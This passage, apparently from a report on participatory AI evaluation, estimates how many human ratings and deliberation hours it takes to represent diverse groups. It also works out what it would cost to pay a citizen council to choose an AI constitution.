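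How the evaluator divides the ratings among cases matters as much as the number of ratings. In the simulations, majority votes worked best with many cases and a few raters each. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per case, so 1,000 ratings would cover fewer than 100 cases. If the evaluator wants at least ten raters from each of four groups, 1,000 ratings would cover at most 25 cases. Covering 100 cases would take at least 4,000 ratings, so representing more groups multiplies the cost even at the same rate of pay.

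Discussion takes even more time. A three-hour workshop for 12 people uses 36 hours of their time, slightly more than the 1,000 ratings, and may cover only a few cases. If the three-month briefing in Frazier's proposal were full-time, it would take about 52,000 hours of the council members' time. Paying them even $10 an hour would cost about $520,000 before they had chosen a constitution. A government could easily afford that but most advocacy organisations could not, which is a practical reason to have the developer or the buyer pay while someone else controls the budget.
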